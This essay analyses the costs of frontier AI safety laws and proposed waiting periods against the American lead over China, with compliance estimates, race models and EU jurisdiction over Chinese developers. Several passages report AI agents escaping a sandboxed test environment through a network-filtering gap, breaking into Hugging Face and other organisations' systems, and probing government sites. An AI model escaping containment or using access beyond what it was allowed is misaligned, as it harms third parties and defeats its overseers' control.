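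Anthropic has promised more than any of these laws requires. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has already carried out one such review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

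That review also shows that disclosure carries a competitive risk as well as a financial cost. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers move faster. A law that forced companies to publish such material could help Chinese competitors directly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid most of this problem by letting developers redact trade secrets and security information, but the public learns less as a result.

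Companies do not always keep up voluntary work, though. If competition tempted a company to halve its testing, a law that prevented the cut would cost the company whatever it had hoped to save. Complying with the same law could therefore cost close to nothing when competition is weak and a substantial amount when it is intense, which is also when the law would do the most for safety.

### Alexander's estimate

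Alexander begins with two nonprofits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research. He guesses that their yearly budgets are $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he rounds the total up to $25 million for a company that did the same work itself. He expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. Testing would then add

$25 million / $25 billion = 0.1 percent

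to the cost, or about 0.03 percent at the upper figure.

People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of proposals, which he expects to include outside audits and technology to verify chip locations. A company that spends 2 percent of a fixed budget on compliance has 98 percent left for computing, which would reduce the tenfold American advantage to 9.8-fold. The 2025 laws alone would reduce it to 9.9-fold.

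Alexander also estimates that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years. If each equal multiplication of compute adds the same amount of time, the fall from a tenfold to a 9.8-fold advantage would shorten the lead by three to six days. That is smaller than the uncertainty in any published estimate of the lead.

The 1 percent is the weakest part of the numerator. Alexander got it by informally asking an unspecified number of insiders, and it combines delay and money in one figure. The $25 million is probably too high an estimate of the American laws' cost, because they do not prescribe tests and the leading companies were already testing.

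### If training runs are much cheaper

The $25 billion run is a forecast, and frontier models can cost far less. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes both the initial training on text and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

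An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed would take about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Spending $25 million on testing would add 18 percent to that, instead of 0.1 percent. The largest models surely cost more, and a reply to backslashN suggests that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may be above 10²⁶. Kaplan's statement also doesn't cover OpenAI's spending.

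A round $1 billion for a run is therefore a reasonable test of Alexander's argument, as is a $10 billion yearly research budget, which also pays for staff, experiments and failed runs. The last two columns of the table use the larger sum of $250 million, which is the insiders' 1 percent of a $25 billion run, kept as a fixed sum.

| Spending for comparison | $25 million as a share | $250 million as a share | Tenfold advantage becomes | Time lost |
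|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion run | 0.1% | 1% | 9.9-fold | 2 to 3 days |
| $10 billion yearly research budget | 0.25% | 2.5% | 9.75-fold | 4 to 8 days |
| $1 billion run | 2.5% | 25% | 7.5-fold | 1.5 to 3 months |

The bottom row would matter a lot when the lead is only about five months. But it assumes that compliance would still cost $250 million for a run that is 25 times cheaper. The insiders gave their estimate as a percentage, and 1 percent of a $1 billion run is $10 million. Some costs, such as lawyers and test design, are fixed, so the true share for a run of that size is probably above 1 percent, but it seems unlikely to reach 25 percent under laws that mostly require documents.

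The yearly research budget is the better comparison because the nonprofits' budgets that Alexander started from are also yearly and cover tests of several companies' models. In addition, a developer that releases five models a year can reuse most of its tests, and its position against Chinese competitors depends on its whole research programme. On this measure, Alexander's conclusion still holds after the correction, although his estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.25 percent for testing and from 1 to 2.5 percent in total.

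Kaplan's evidence poses a different problem for Alexander, because it makes compute a less reliable measure of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. If better methods account for much of the progress, losing 2 percent of compute matters even less than Alexander thought. Distracting the researchers who invent those methods could matter more, and a dollar estimate of compliance costs would include little of that loss.

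The 10²⁶ figure is also the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so most of the Claude models of 2026 may fall outside those laws' definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still have duties under them for any larger model it trains. But for many releases the American laws may cost nothing because they do not apply, while European rules could still apply because their threshold is lower.

California may change its definition of which models SB 53 covers. The California Department of Technology has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that outsiders currently cannot. A lower threshold would bring more models under the law and raise its total cost, though most of the extra reports would come from companies that already know how to write them.

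### Other estimates of the cost

The closest official estimate is for a rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, under President Biden, that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government every quarter. The department estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an analysis for AEI. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. Even if lawyers did all the work at $100.61 an hour, a rate California's economists have used, each company would pay about $33,500 a year.

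Official estimates like this one rest largely on the judgment of the agency's own staff. When Congress's auditors reviewed 200 such estimates in 2018, they found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. The Commerce Department's figure also covers only reporting, not the tests a company has to do first.

Industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Companies know their costs better than an agency does, but they gain from making a proposed rule look expensive. Pundi X makes technology for paying shops in cryptocurrency, so Wan was not describing a frontier developer's experience. Even the higher figure is about a thirtieth of Alexander's $25 million.

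Rinehart tried a third method, asking three language models to act as a compliance officer. For the first year of the same rule, ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's 380 and Claude's 1,140. Rinehart concludes that officials tend to underestimate costs, but ChatGPT's figure is below the official one. The models had no records of what any company had spent, and a fourfold spread on one rule suggests the estimates were guesses. Rinehart admits that all the estimates are "heroic". The method may be useful for listing tasks that officials have overlooked, but it is weak evidence of what those tasks cost.

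These figures suggest that reporting is cheap and that testing makes up most of the cost of compliance, although none of them measures SB 53, the RAISE Act or the European duties directly. The European rules require testing and back that requirement with large fines, so they probably cost more than the American ones.

### Why laws on everyday uses may cost more

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was expensive because it covered a great many ordinary employers, schools and hospitals, whereas a frontier safety law binds a handful of very rich companies. As Alexander describes the Colorado law, it required these organisations to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year, tell the people affected and let them appeal. Colorado later postponed the start from February to June 2026. This comparison uses the law as passed in 2024, regardless of later amendments.

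California's economists have estimated the cost of similar duties in that state's privacy rules, which would require businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions to notify consumers and let them opt out. The economists expected this to take a programmer 240 to 360 hours, or about $22,000 to $33,000 for each business in the first year. That sum would be negligible for OpenAI, but it might lead a small employer to decide against using AI.

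The rules could cover up to 52,326 businesses. The economists averaged three assumptions about how many would be affected and estimated a cost of $835 million in the first year, then $125 million to $250 million a year. Rinehart's objection to the averaging has some merit. If all the businesses had to comply at the upper cost, the first year would cost $1.7 billion.

Rinehart's ten-year total for these rules, $18 billion to $28 billion, looks ten times too high. The official first-year and later costs, discounted at Rinehart's rate of 2 percent a year, total between $1.8 billion and $2.8 billion, which is still a large cost for one part of one state's privacy rules.

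By comparison, if 15 frontier developers each spent $25 million a year on testing, the total would be $375 million, less than half of California's first-year figure. At the pessimistic estimate of $250 million each, the total would be $3.75 billion, more than California's figure. So laws on everyday uses probably cost more in total than the frontier safety laws, but this depends on frontier compliance costs staying near the lower estimate.

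The official totals also leave out businesses that give up on AI because they fear the rules. Alexander considers this the greater danger in the competition with China. Such a loss would not show up as a shorter lead in frontier models, and repealing SB 53 would do nothing to prevent it.

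## Waiting periods and how much lead they use up

A waiting period could use up far more of the American lead than any duty in the current laws. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on research spends about $27 million a day, which is more than the $25 million Scott Alexander allowed for a year of testing. A rule that stopped all of that research for 30 days would idle about $820 million worth of staff and computers.

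American developers have much more capital than Chinese ones and can hire extra testers without giving up much research, but they can't recover a month in which nobody worked. Alexander's estimate of 1 to 2 percent in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* therefore does not apply to long waiting periods. A developer that stopped all research for 90 days twice a year would lose 49 percent of the year. In practice, waiting periods rarely stop all research, and some stop none.

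### What has to wait

A release delay keeps a finished model from the public. The developer loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model and start on the next one. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a real case from June 2026, when the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A 30-day delay of this kind shortens the public lead by a month but barely changes the true lead, which counts unreleased models. Long, frequent release delays would eventually slow research too, because sales help pay for computing power.

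An internal-use delay keeps the developer's own staff from using a new model to build the next one. This hardly mattered when AI was little help to AI researchers, but it matters now. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

A training delay postpones or interrupts the training of the next model. Only training delays and internal-use delays slow the frontier itself.

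A law's definition of "deployment" can determine which kind of delay its safety tests cause. The tests can cause only a release delay if a developer must finish them before selling a model, but they cause an internal-use delay if it must finish them before its own engineers may use the model.

### The waits that governments and companies have proposed

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 creating a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful new models 30 days before their public release. An earlier version, which Trump declined to sign, set the period at 90 days, according to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026).

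The order can at most delay a release, and it may not even do that. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview for more than a month before its launch, so a 30-day government test could have run during that time without delaying the launch. The 90-day version of the test would have been more likely to delay a release.

Amodei's proposal of November 2026 concerns internal use. Companies could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than its predecessors to help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants the delay to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, which build theirs, without any human understanding or intervention. A ban on all AI assistance would be hard to define because AI companies have for years used models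 for simpler tasks, such as writing code that filters training data. A waiting period avoids that problem by limiting how soon a company can use a new model rather than what it can use the model for.

The same essay proposes letting the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. This power could use up more lead than the waiting period does, because a block has no fixed end. The loss is also harder to quantify, since it depends on how often officials would use the power.

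Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that it could lengthen over time. The wait applies to each model that advances the frontier, but it restricts only research meant to make future models more capable, so the company's safety researchers can use a new model immediately. As worded, the commitment doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the model during the 14 days. If Anthropic did, researchers elsewhere could use the model to improve their own AI before Anthropic's researchers could.

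Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait Anthropic offers hopelessly short. Häggström compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would delay research by at most 84 days in total. That is little time for safety research, but it also gives up little of the lead.

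### Pauses and delays in autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both lost time in autumn 2026, although no law required them to wait. On 25 September OpenAI stopped training its latest models, its second halt in three months. The first followed the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements OpenAI made after that attack had proved insufficient.

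This time an agent in a closed test environment had found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot outside. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and stopped using them internally to operate software tools. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one. The pause delayed training and internal use but did not interrupt sales, the reverse of what the government had done to Anthropic in June.

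OpenAI paused training and expects to do so again as its models improve, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company set no end date for the pause, saying it would resume only when it was confident of its additional safeguards.

Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company pushed its next model back six weeks, to January 2027, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". Moving staff can also slow a company, even without a waiting period, because those people are no longer making models more capable.

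These decisions are a little surprising, because AI companies usually say they can't slow down alone. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) in July gave the usual reason, that a company acting alone would lose ground to less cautious competitors. Both companies have now shown they will accept delays of a few weeks on their own, although OpenAI's came after a failure and neither has agreed to a long pause.

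The delay from a mandate should also be compared with the delays it might prevent. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If slower, more careful work prevented such failures, it might delay American developers little overall. A mandate that delayed a company by eight weeks but prevented a six-week shutdown would slow it by only two weeks.

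This argument is stronger for some mandates than for others. The September escape happened during training, so a waiting period that started after training would not have prevented it, though better security for the test environment might have.

### How fast waits use up a lead

In the worst case for a mandate, all research stops during the wait while Chinese developers continue at full speed. Even then, a one-off 30-day delay shortens the lead by at most one month. An eight-month lead falls to seven months and a three-month lead to two, and the loss doesn't grow afterwards.

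Waits that recur are more expensive because the losses add up. Two 90-day waits a year cost six months a year, which would use up an eight-month lead in 16 months and a three-month lead in six. If half of the American slowdown passes through to Chinese developers, the net loss is three months a year, and the same leads last 32 and 12 months. In general,

years until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (waits per year × length of each wait × share of research lost × (1 − pass-through))

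with the lead and the waits both in months. The table applies this to leads of eight, five and three months. Five months is the best estimate for the second half of 2026.

| Waits each year | Research lost during a wait | Pass-through | Net loss a year | 8-month lead lasts | 5-month lead lasts | 3-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 14 days | All | None | 0.9 months | 103 months | 64 months | 39 months |
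| Two of 60 days | All | None | 4 months | 24 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Two of 90 days | All | None | 6 months | 16 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Two of 90 days | All | Half | 3 months | 32 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| Two of 90 days | Half | Half | 1.5 months | 64 months | 40 months | 24 months |

These are averages, and a real lead would shrink in steps. A developer with a three-month lead that stops work completely for 90 days has no lead left at the end, even if the next wait is months away. A long wait is therefore riskier for a developer with a small lead than its yearly average suggests.

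The table also assumes that nothing else changes the lead, such as the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad.

The number of waits matters as much as their length, and that number depends on which models trigger a wait. Amodei's proposal applies to models that are significantly more capable, so a developer might have one or two waits a year. If every small improvement triggered a 90-day wait, the waits would overlap, and the developer would always be doing research with models at least 90 days old.

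### Research during a wait

An internal-use delay doesn't send researchers home. They carry on with the previous model, so the delay costs only the extra progress they would have made with the new one:

days lost = days of waiting × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new model)

If the new model would let a company do research 25 percent faster, a 90-day wait sets the company back 18 days. The same wait would set it back 45 days if the model doubled the speed of research, and 81 days if the model multiplied it by ten. A waiting period therefore uses up little of a company's lead while each new model helps only a little, and more as AI takes over more of the research. Amodei intends this, and has compared the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps a chain reaction from running out of control.

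In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the total effect using a detailed model of how AI might speed up its own development. In their model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Each delay is more than twice as long as a single wait because every new generation of AI models brings another wait. The delays aren't much longer than that because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

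Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay two earlier milestones, the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

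The two sets of results are consistent, since the delay grows as more generations go by. But both use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and Lifland's figures are medians from very wide distributions. If AI speeds up research less than that model assumes, the waits would delay progress less and use up less of the lead.

Four months is a lot compared with the lead over China. If American developers were five months ahead and Chinese developers did not slow down at all, a 60-day wait would leave the Americans about one month ahead when they reached superintelligence. A three-month lead would be gone before then. If half of the slowdown passed through to Chinese developers, the wait would shorten the lead by about two months, so American developers would stay ahead in both cases. A 14-day wait would shorten the lead by little more than a month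 even if Chinese developers did not slow down.

In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but a small figure makes sense because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and a training run that starts six weeks later can use whatever the researchers have learned by then. If this is roughly right, Amodei's "very substantial" delay will use up almost none of the American lead, but it will also add almost no time for safety work. The 14-day wait, though shorter, would slow Anthropic more if the company kept to it through every later generation.

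Faster research also makes each month of lead matter more, so losing two months, which would have been minor in 2024, could now be serious. A leader whose AI speeds up its research may be extending its lead every month until its followers have equally useful AI. A waiting period also keeps the developer from gaining this extra lead, a loss the table leaves out.

Parrack is more optimistic that the United States could make up lost time. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. American companies could then match the Chinese pace with part of their computing power and use the rest for safety and security.

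The record so far gives some reason to doubt that American developers have been moving 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones. If they had, the lead, as usually measured, would have grown by more than five months every year. It has not, probably because followers need less compute than leaders. Parrack's advantage might appear if the Americans slowed so much that the Chinese had to explore for themselves, but no one has seen that happen.

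Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for research. Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute. A company that halved its research compute would then keep about 71 percent of its speed and lose three and a half months of progress a year. That is less than it would lose in two complete 90-day standstills. The loss would also build up gradually, so the government could relax the cap if the lead became too small.

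### Slowing down within the lead

According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slowed down more than that, he argues, those projects would run the risks that American companies were taking care to avoid. Even if the projects escaped disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

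The condition treats the lead as a budget, and pass-through makes the budget larger:

largest total slowdown = lead ÷ (1 − pass-through)

A five-month lead allows American developers to slow down by five months if none of the slowdown passes through to Chinese developers, and by ten months if half of it does. But in the same essay Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. To gain one year without falling behind, American developers would need 58 percent of their slowdown to pass through, and to gain two years, 79 percent. With an eight-month lead, the figures are 33 and 67 percent. Amodei's hope is therefore compatible with his condition only if Chinese developers also slow down a good deal, or if the lead grows.

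Amodei has a plan for making the lead grow. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's November essay answers the worry about China by pointing to other ways of restraining the country, and supports three bills, including AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei also argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. It is clearly large enough for a 14-day wait, but it would cover two 90-day waits a year only for a while, unless research continued through most of each wait.

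Bauschard objects that a lead has to be in a specific ability. In Bauschard's view, a lead counts if it changes what one country can do to the other, such as by allowing a cyberattack that the victim can't detect or stop. Chinese models lag further behind in hacking than on a general index, so a government that measured the lead by hacking could justify a longer slowdown. Given Amodei's reasons for wanting a lead, hacking and military uses are the better measure.

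Using the whole lead would also be unwise, because no one knows its size to within a couple of months. A government that believed it had five months, and used all five, would be two months behind if the true figure was three. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, Lifland thinks American developers should go as slowly as they can without losing. This plan would make better use of the time if China agreed, but would use up part of the American lead if it refused.

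### Mathematical models of a race

Researchers studied the trade-off between speed and safety mathematically before any government considered a waiting period. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's progress is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the most progress wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, so it is 60 percent if the winner's safety is 0.4.

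Suppose there are two teams and everyone knows their capabilities. The gap between them is 0.4, and each team thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win, but if it chose more, the follower could overtake it by being more reckless. A larger gap lets the leader be safer. So does less hostility between the teams, because a follower that doesn't much mind losing won't take great risks to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, surprisingly, that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

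Under the same equations, a law that binds only the leader changes nothing if it requires a safety level of 0.4, because the leader would have chosen that level anyway. If the law requires 0.6, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 percent to just over 80 percent. If it requires complete safety, the follower wins with a level of almost 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to just over 40 percent, but the follower has the powerful AI. In this example, any requirement above 0.4 makes the leader lose, and the danger falls only if the requirement is above 0.8.

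A law that binds both teams does far better. If neither may go below a safety level of 0.6, the leader can choose almost complete safety, since the follower would have to break the law to overtake it. This is the strongest theoretical argument for an agreement with China, and a fair argument against a one-sided mandate that delays the leader by more than its lead, though not against one that delays it by less.

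The model's main weakness is that it assumes a race with a single finish line, in which a developer that falls behind loses everything. In practice, developers have kept overtaking one another. The model also assumes that all safety work slows progress, but OpenAI's experience in the autumn shows that neglecting safety can cause delays too.

Han and three co-authors reach a more qualified conclusion in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In their model, developers move step by step towards a large prize and copy whichever strategy does best. Careless developers move faster than careful ones but risk a disaster that loses them everything. When the prize is close, the outcome depends on how much speed carelessness adds and how likely a disaster is. If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, careful development is better for the group whenever the chance of disaster is above 33 percent, but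 developers tend to become careful on their own only when it is above 78 percent. Regulation helps between those figures, but below 33 percent it holds back progress that was worth the risk.

In this model, which assumes that all developers start level, a careful developer loses the race to a careless one. That seems to count against a law that binds only one side, but a lead could change the result. If the careful developer started eight months ahead, a competitor moving 1.5 times as fast would need 16 months to catch up, so the careful developer would win any shorter race. A three-month lead would last only six months. The model also assumes that a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If a catastrophe hurt everyone, carelessness would make the group worse off at odds of disaster much lower than 33 percent. But the careless developer would bear only part of the harm, so the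 risk would discourage it less.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two rival states, one ahead of the other, that can each trade safety for better performance. Their behavior depends on the gap between them and on how much each fears the other's victory compared with an accident. A state that is behind and badly wants to avoid losing may take risks that the leader does not need to take.

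A law that binds only the leading state would narrow that gap, which could lead the other state to take either more or fewer risks. The other state would need to take fewer risks to catch up, but its better chance of winning might make risks that once seemed pointless look worthwhile. Treating each state as one decision-maker also simplifies the situation, because the Chinese developers are separate companies that compete with one another. They might cut corners to beat a domestic competitor even if the American lead did not change.

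The models by Armstrong and Han also leave out what followers learn from the leader. In both, followers advance at the same rate whatever the leader does, which amounts to assuming a pass-through of zero. If Chinese developers depend on American discoveries, both models overstate how much lead a one-sided mandate gives away.

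## Whether the rules bind Chinese developers, and where customers go

In mathematical models of a race, a safety law can do great damage if it binds only the leader. The existing laws are less one-sided, since the EU AI Act covers Chinese models on the European market and the California and New York laws make no exception for foreign companies. In practice, most Chinese models probably fall below the American compute threshold, and a government has little power over a developer with no staff or money in its territory. Customers have moved a lot of work to Chinese models, mainly because they are cheap and open, and nothing published so far traces that move to a safety mandate.

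### Whom each law covers

The AI Act's duties apply to the "provider" that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Act also covers foreign providers if organisations in the EU use their systems' output. The Act's preamble counts direct download as one way of placing a model on the market, so a developer can fall under the Act without a European office or any European sales.

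Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer stays responsible when another company builds its model into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

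An open-source licence removes only some of the duties. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free licence does not have to write technical documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption ends once a model reaches 10²⁵ operations, where the duties for systemic risk begin. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. This gives extra time to OpenAI for o1 as well as to DeepSeek for R1.

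California and New York instead impose duties on whoever trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The $500 million revenue threshold, which counts affiliates' revenue, only separates "large" developers from the rest. Smaller developers must still publish a report with each frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. But according to Gluck's comparison, California's attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, so a smaller one risks little by ignoring SB 53.

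New York's RAISE Act further limits its coverage to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no such limit, and Governor Newsom presented it as a blueprint for places beyond California. A California court would still need jurisdiction over a company in Hangzhou.

### Three Chinese developers abroad

Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max but doesn't release the weights. Epoch AI's speculative estimates imply that training it took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and far below the American one. If Alibaba sells the service to a company in Paris, it owes the EU the same testing and incident reports that OpenAI would owe for a similar model. If it sells to a company in New York or Los Angeles, neither state's law requires anything of it, even though its revenue is far above $500 million. An American company with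 a model that size would owe nothing either. If Alibaba trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and offered it to New Yorkers, both laws would treat it as a large frontier developer.

DeepSeek has its own app and paid service, but many users need only its weights. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt downloads them and runs the model on its own computers. The MIT licence that DeepSeek mostly uses excludes no country, so DeepSeek remains the provider under the Commission's guidelines. If a bank in New York does the same, SB 53's definition of deployment seems to fit, since it includes making a model available for others to copy. RAISE's test seems to fit too, because the bank operates the model in New York. Both laws would apply if training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, but the duties would fall on DeepSeek, not the bank. DeepSeek does not publish its revenue, so outsiders can't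 tell whether it would count as a large developer.

Moonshot's Kimi models show a different gap. A regulator could easily reach the offices and bank accounts of an American cloud company that hosts the weights and sells access to them, but neither state law gives that company any duties, because it did not train the model. Moonshot would have duties under those laws only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took about a twenty-fourth of that. K2 Thinking was below the European threshold as well. The later K3 models are probably above it, in which case Moonshot would owe the full European duties no matter who hosts them.

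The American threshold therefore leaves out Chinese developers mostly because they use less compute. Many American models fall below it for the same reason, including most of the Claude models of 2026. If Chinese developers keep getting more capability from each operation, they could build models with dangerous capabilities that neither state law covers.

### Signatures and enforcement

No Chinese developer has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so Chinese companies are not the only ones outside the code. Companies that haven't signed have the same duties under the EU's AI Act but must prove in some other way that they meet them.

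Chinese model developers also stayed out of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations signed. 虎嗅网 suggests a domestic reason, namely that promoting open weights in Europe might prompt the Chinese government to restrict their export.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Some of the Asian companies may well be Chinese, but the Commission did not name them. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

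Most of these letters were probably not about catastrophic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but only some of the most advanced developers about safety. The press has named two recipients in connection with safety, OpenAI and Anthropic (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Both companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, so choosing them is weak evidence of bias against American companies.

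No fine or order against a Chinese developer under a frontier safety law is publicly known. Under the EU AI Act, a startup with €100 million in yearly turnover could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 percent of that turnover. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could be fined more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can collect from Alphabet's European business, but a startup that only posts weights online may have no assets in Europe to collect from. The AI Office is also short-staffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, so it will probably start with the developers that have the most European customers.

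Governments have acted against Chinese AI companies more often on grounds other than AI safety. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. The next month, Governor Hochul barred DeepSeek from New York State's devices and networks, ten months before she signed the RAISE Act. Such measures protect personal data and government secrets, but they do not require testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Italy's order also did not stop anyone from running DeepSeek's weights on their own computers. Chinese companies still lose customers because of these measures, so an account of who bears the burden of Western rules should include them.

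### ITIF's case that the rules spare Chinese companies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (Wooster 2026) that America's allies are weakening American companies and so helping China. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for very large online platforms, covers five American companies but only one Chinese service. American companies have paid 83 percent of all fines under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, although they supply 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services. Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the Digital Markets Act, a year's work for 355 engineers. Wooster adds that Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure what the act required.

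Most of this evidence concerns competition and privacy law. The five American companies under the Digital Markets Act are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Of the three leading frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet's Google, only Google is covered. Meta's 355 engineers are about half a percent of its workforce of more than 70,000.

The 83 percent figure needs a better comparison because privacy fines depend on a company's turnover and how much personal data it handles, and American companies run most of the search engines and social networks that Europeans use. Ireland's data protection authority also fined Chinese-owned TikTok €530 million in 2025, mainly for sending Europeans' data to China.

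Wooster also warns that AI Act fines can reach 7 percent of global revenue. That maximum applies to banned uses of AI, and the maximum for general-purpose models is 3 percent. Wooster expected the Act to become fully enforceable in August 2026, but it did not, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, 高 reports.

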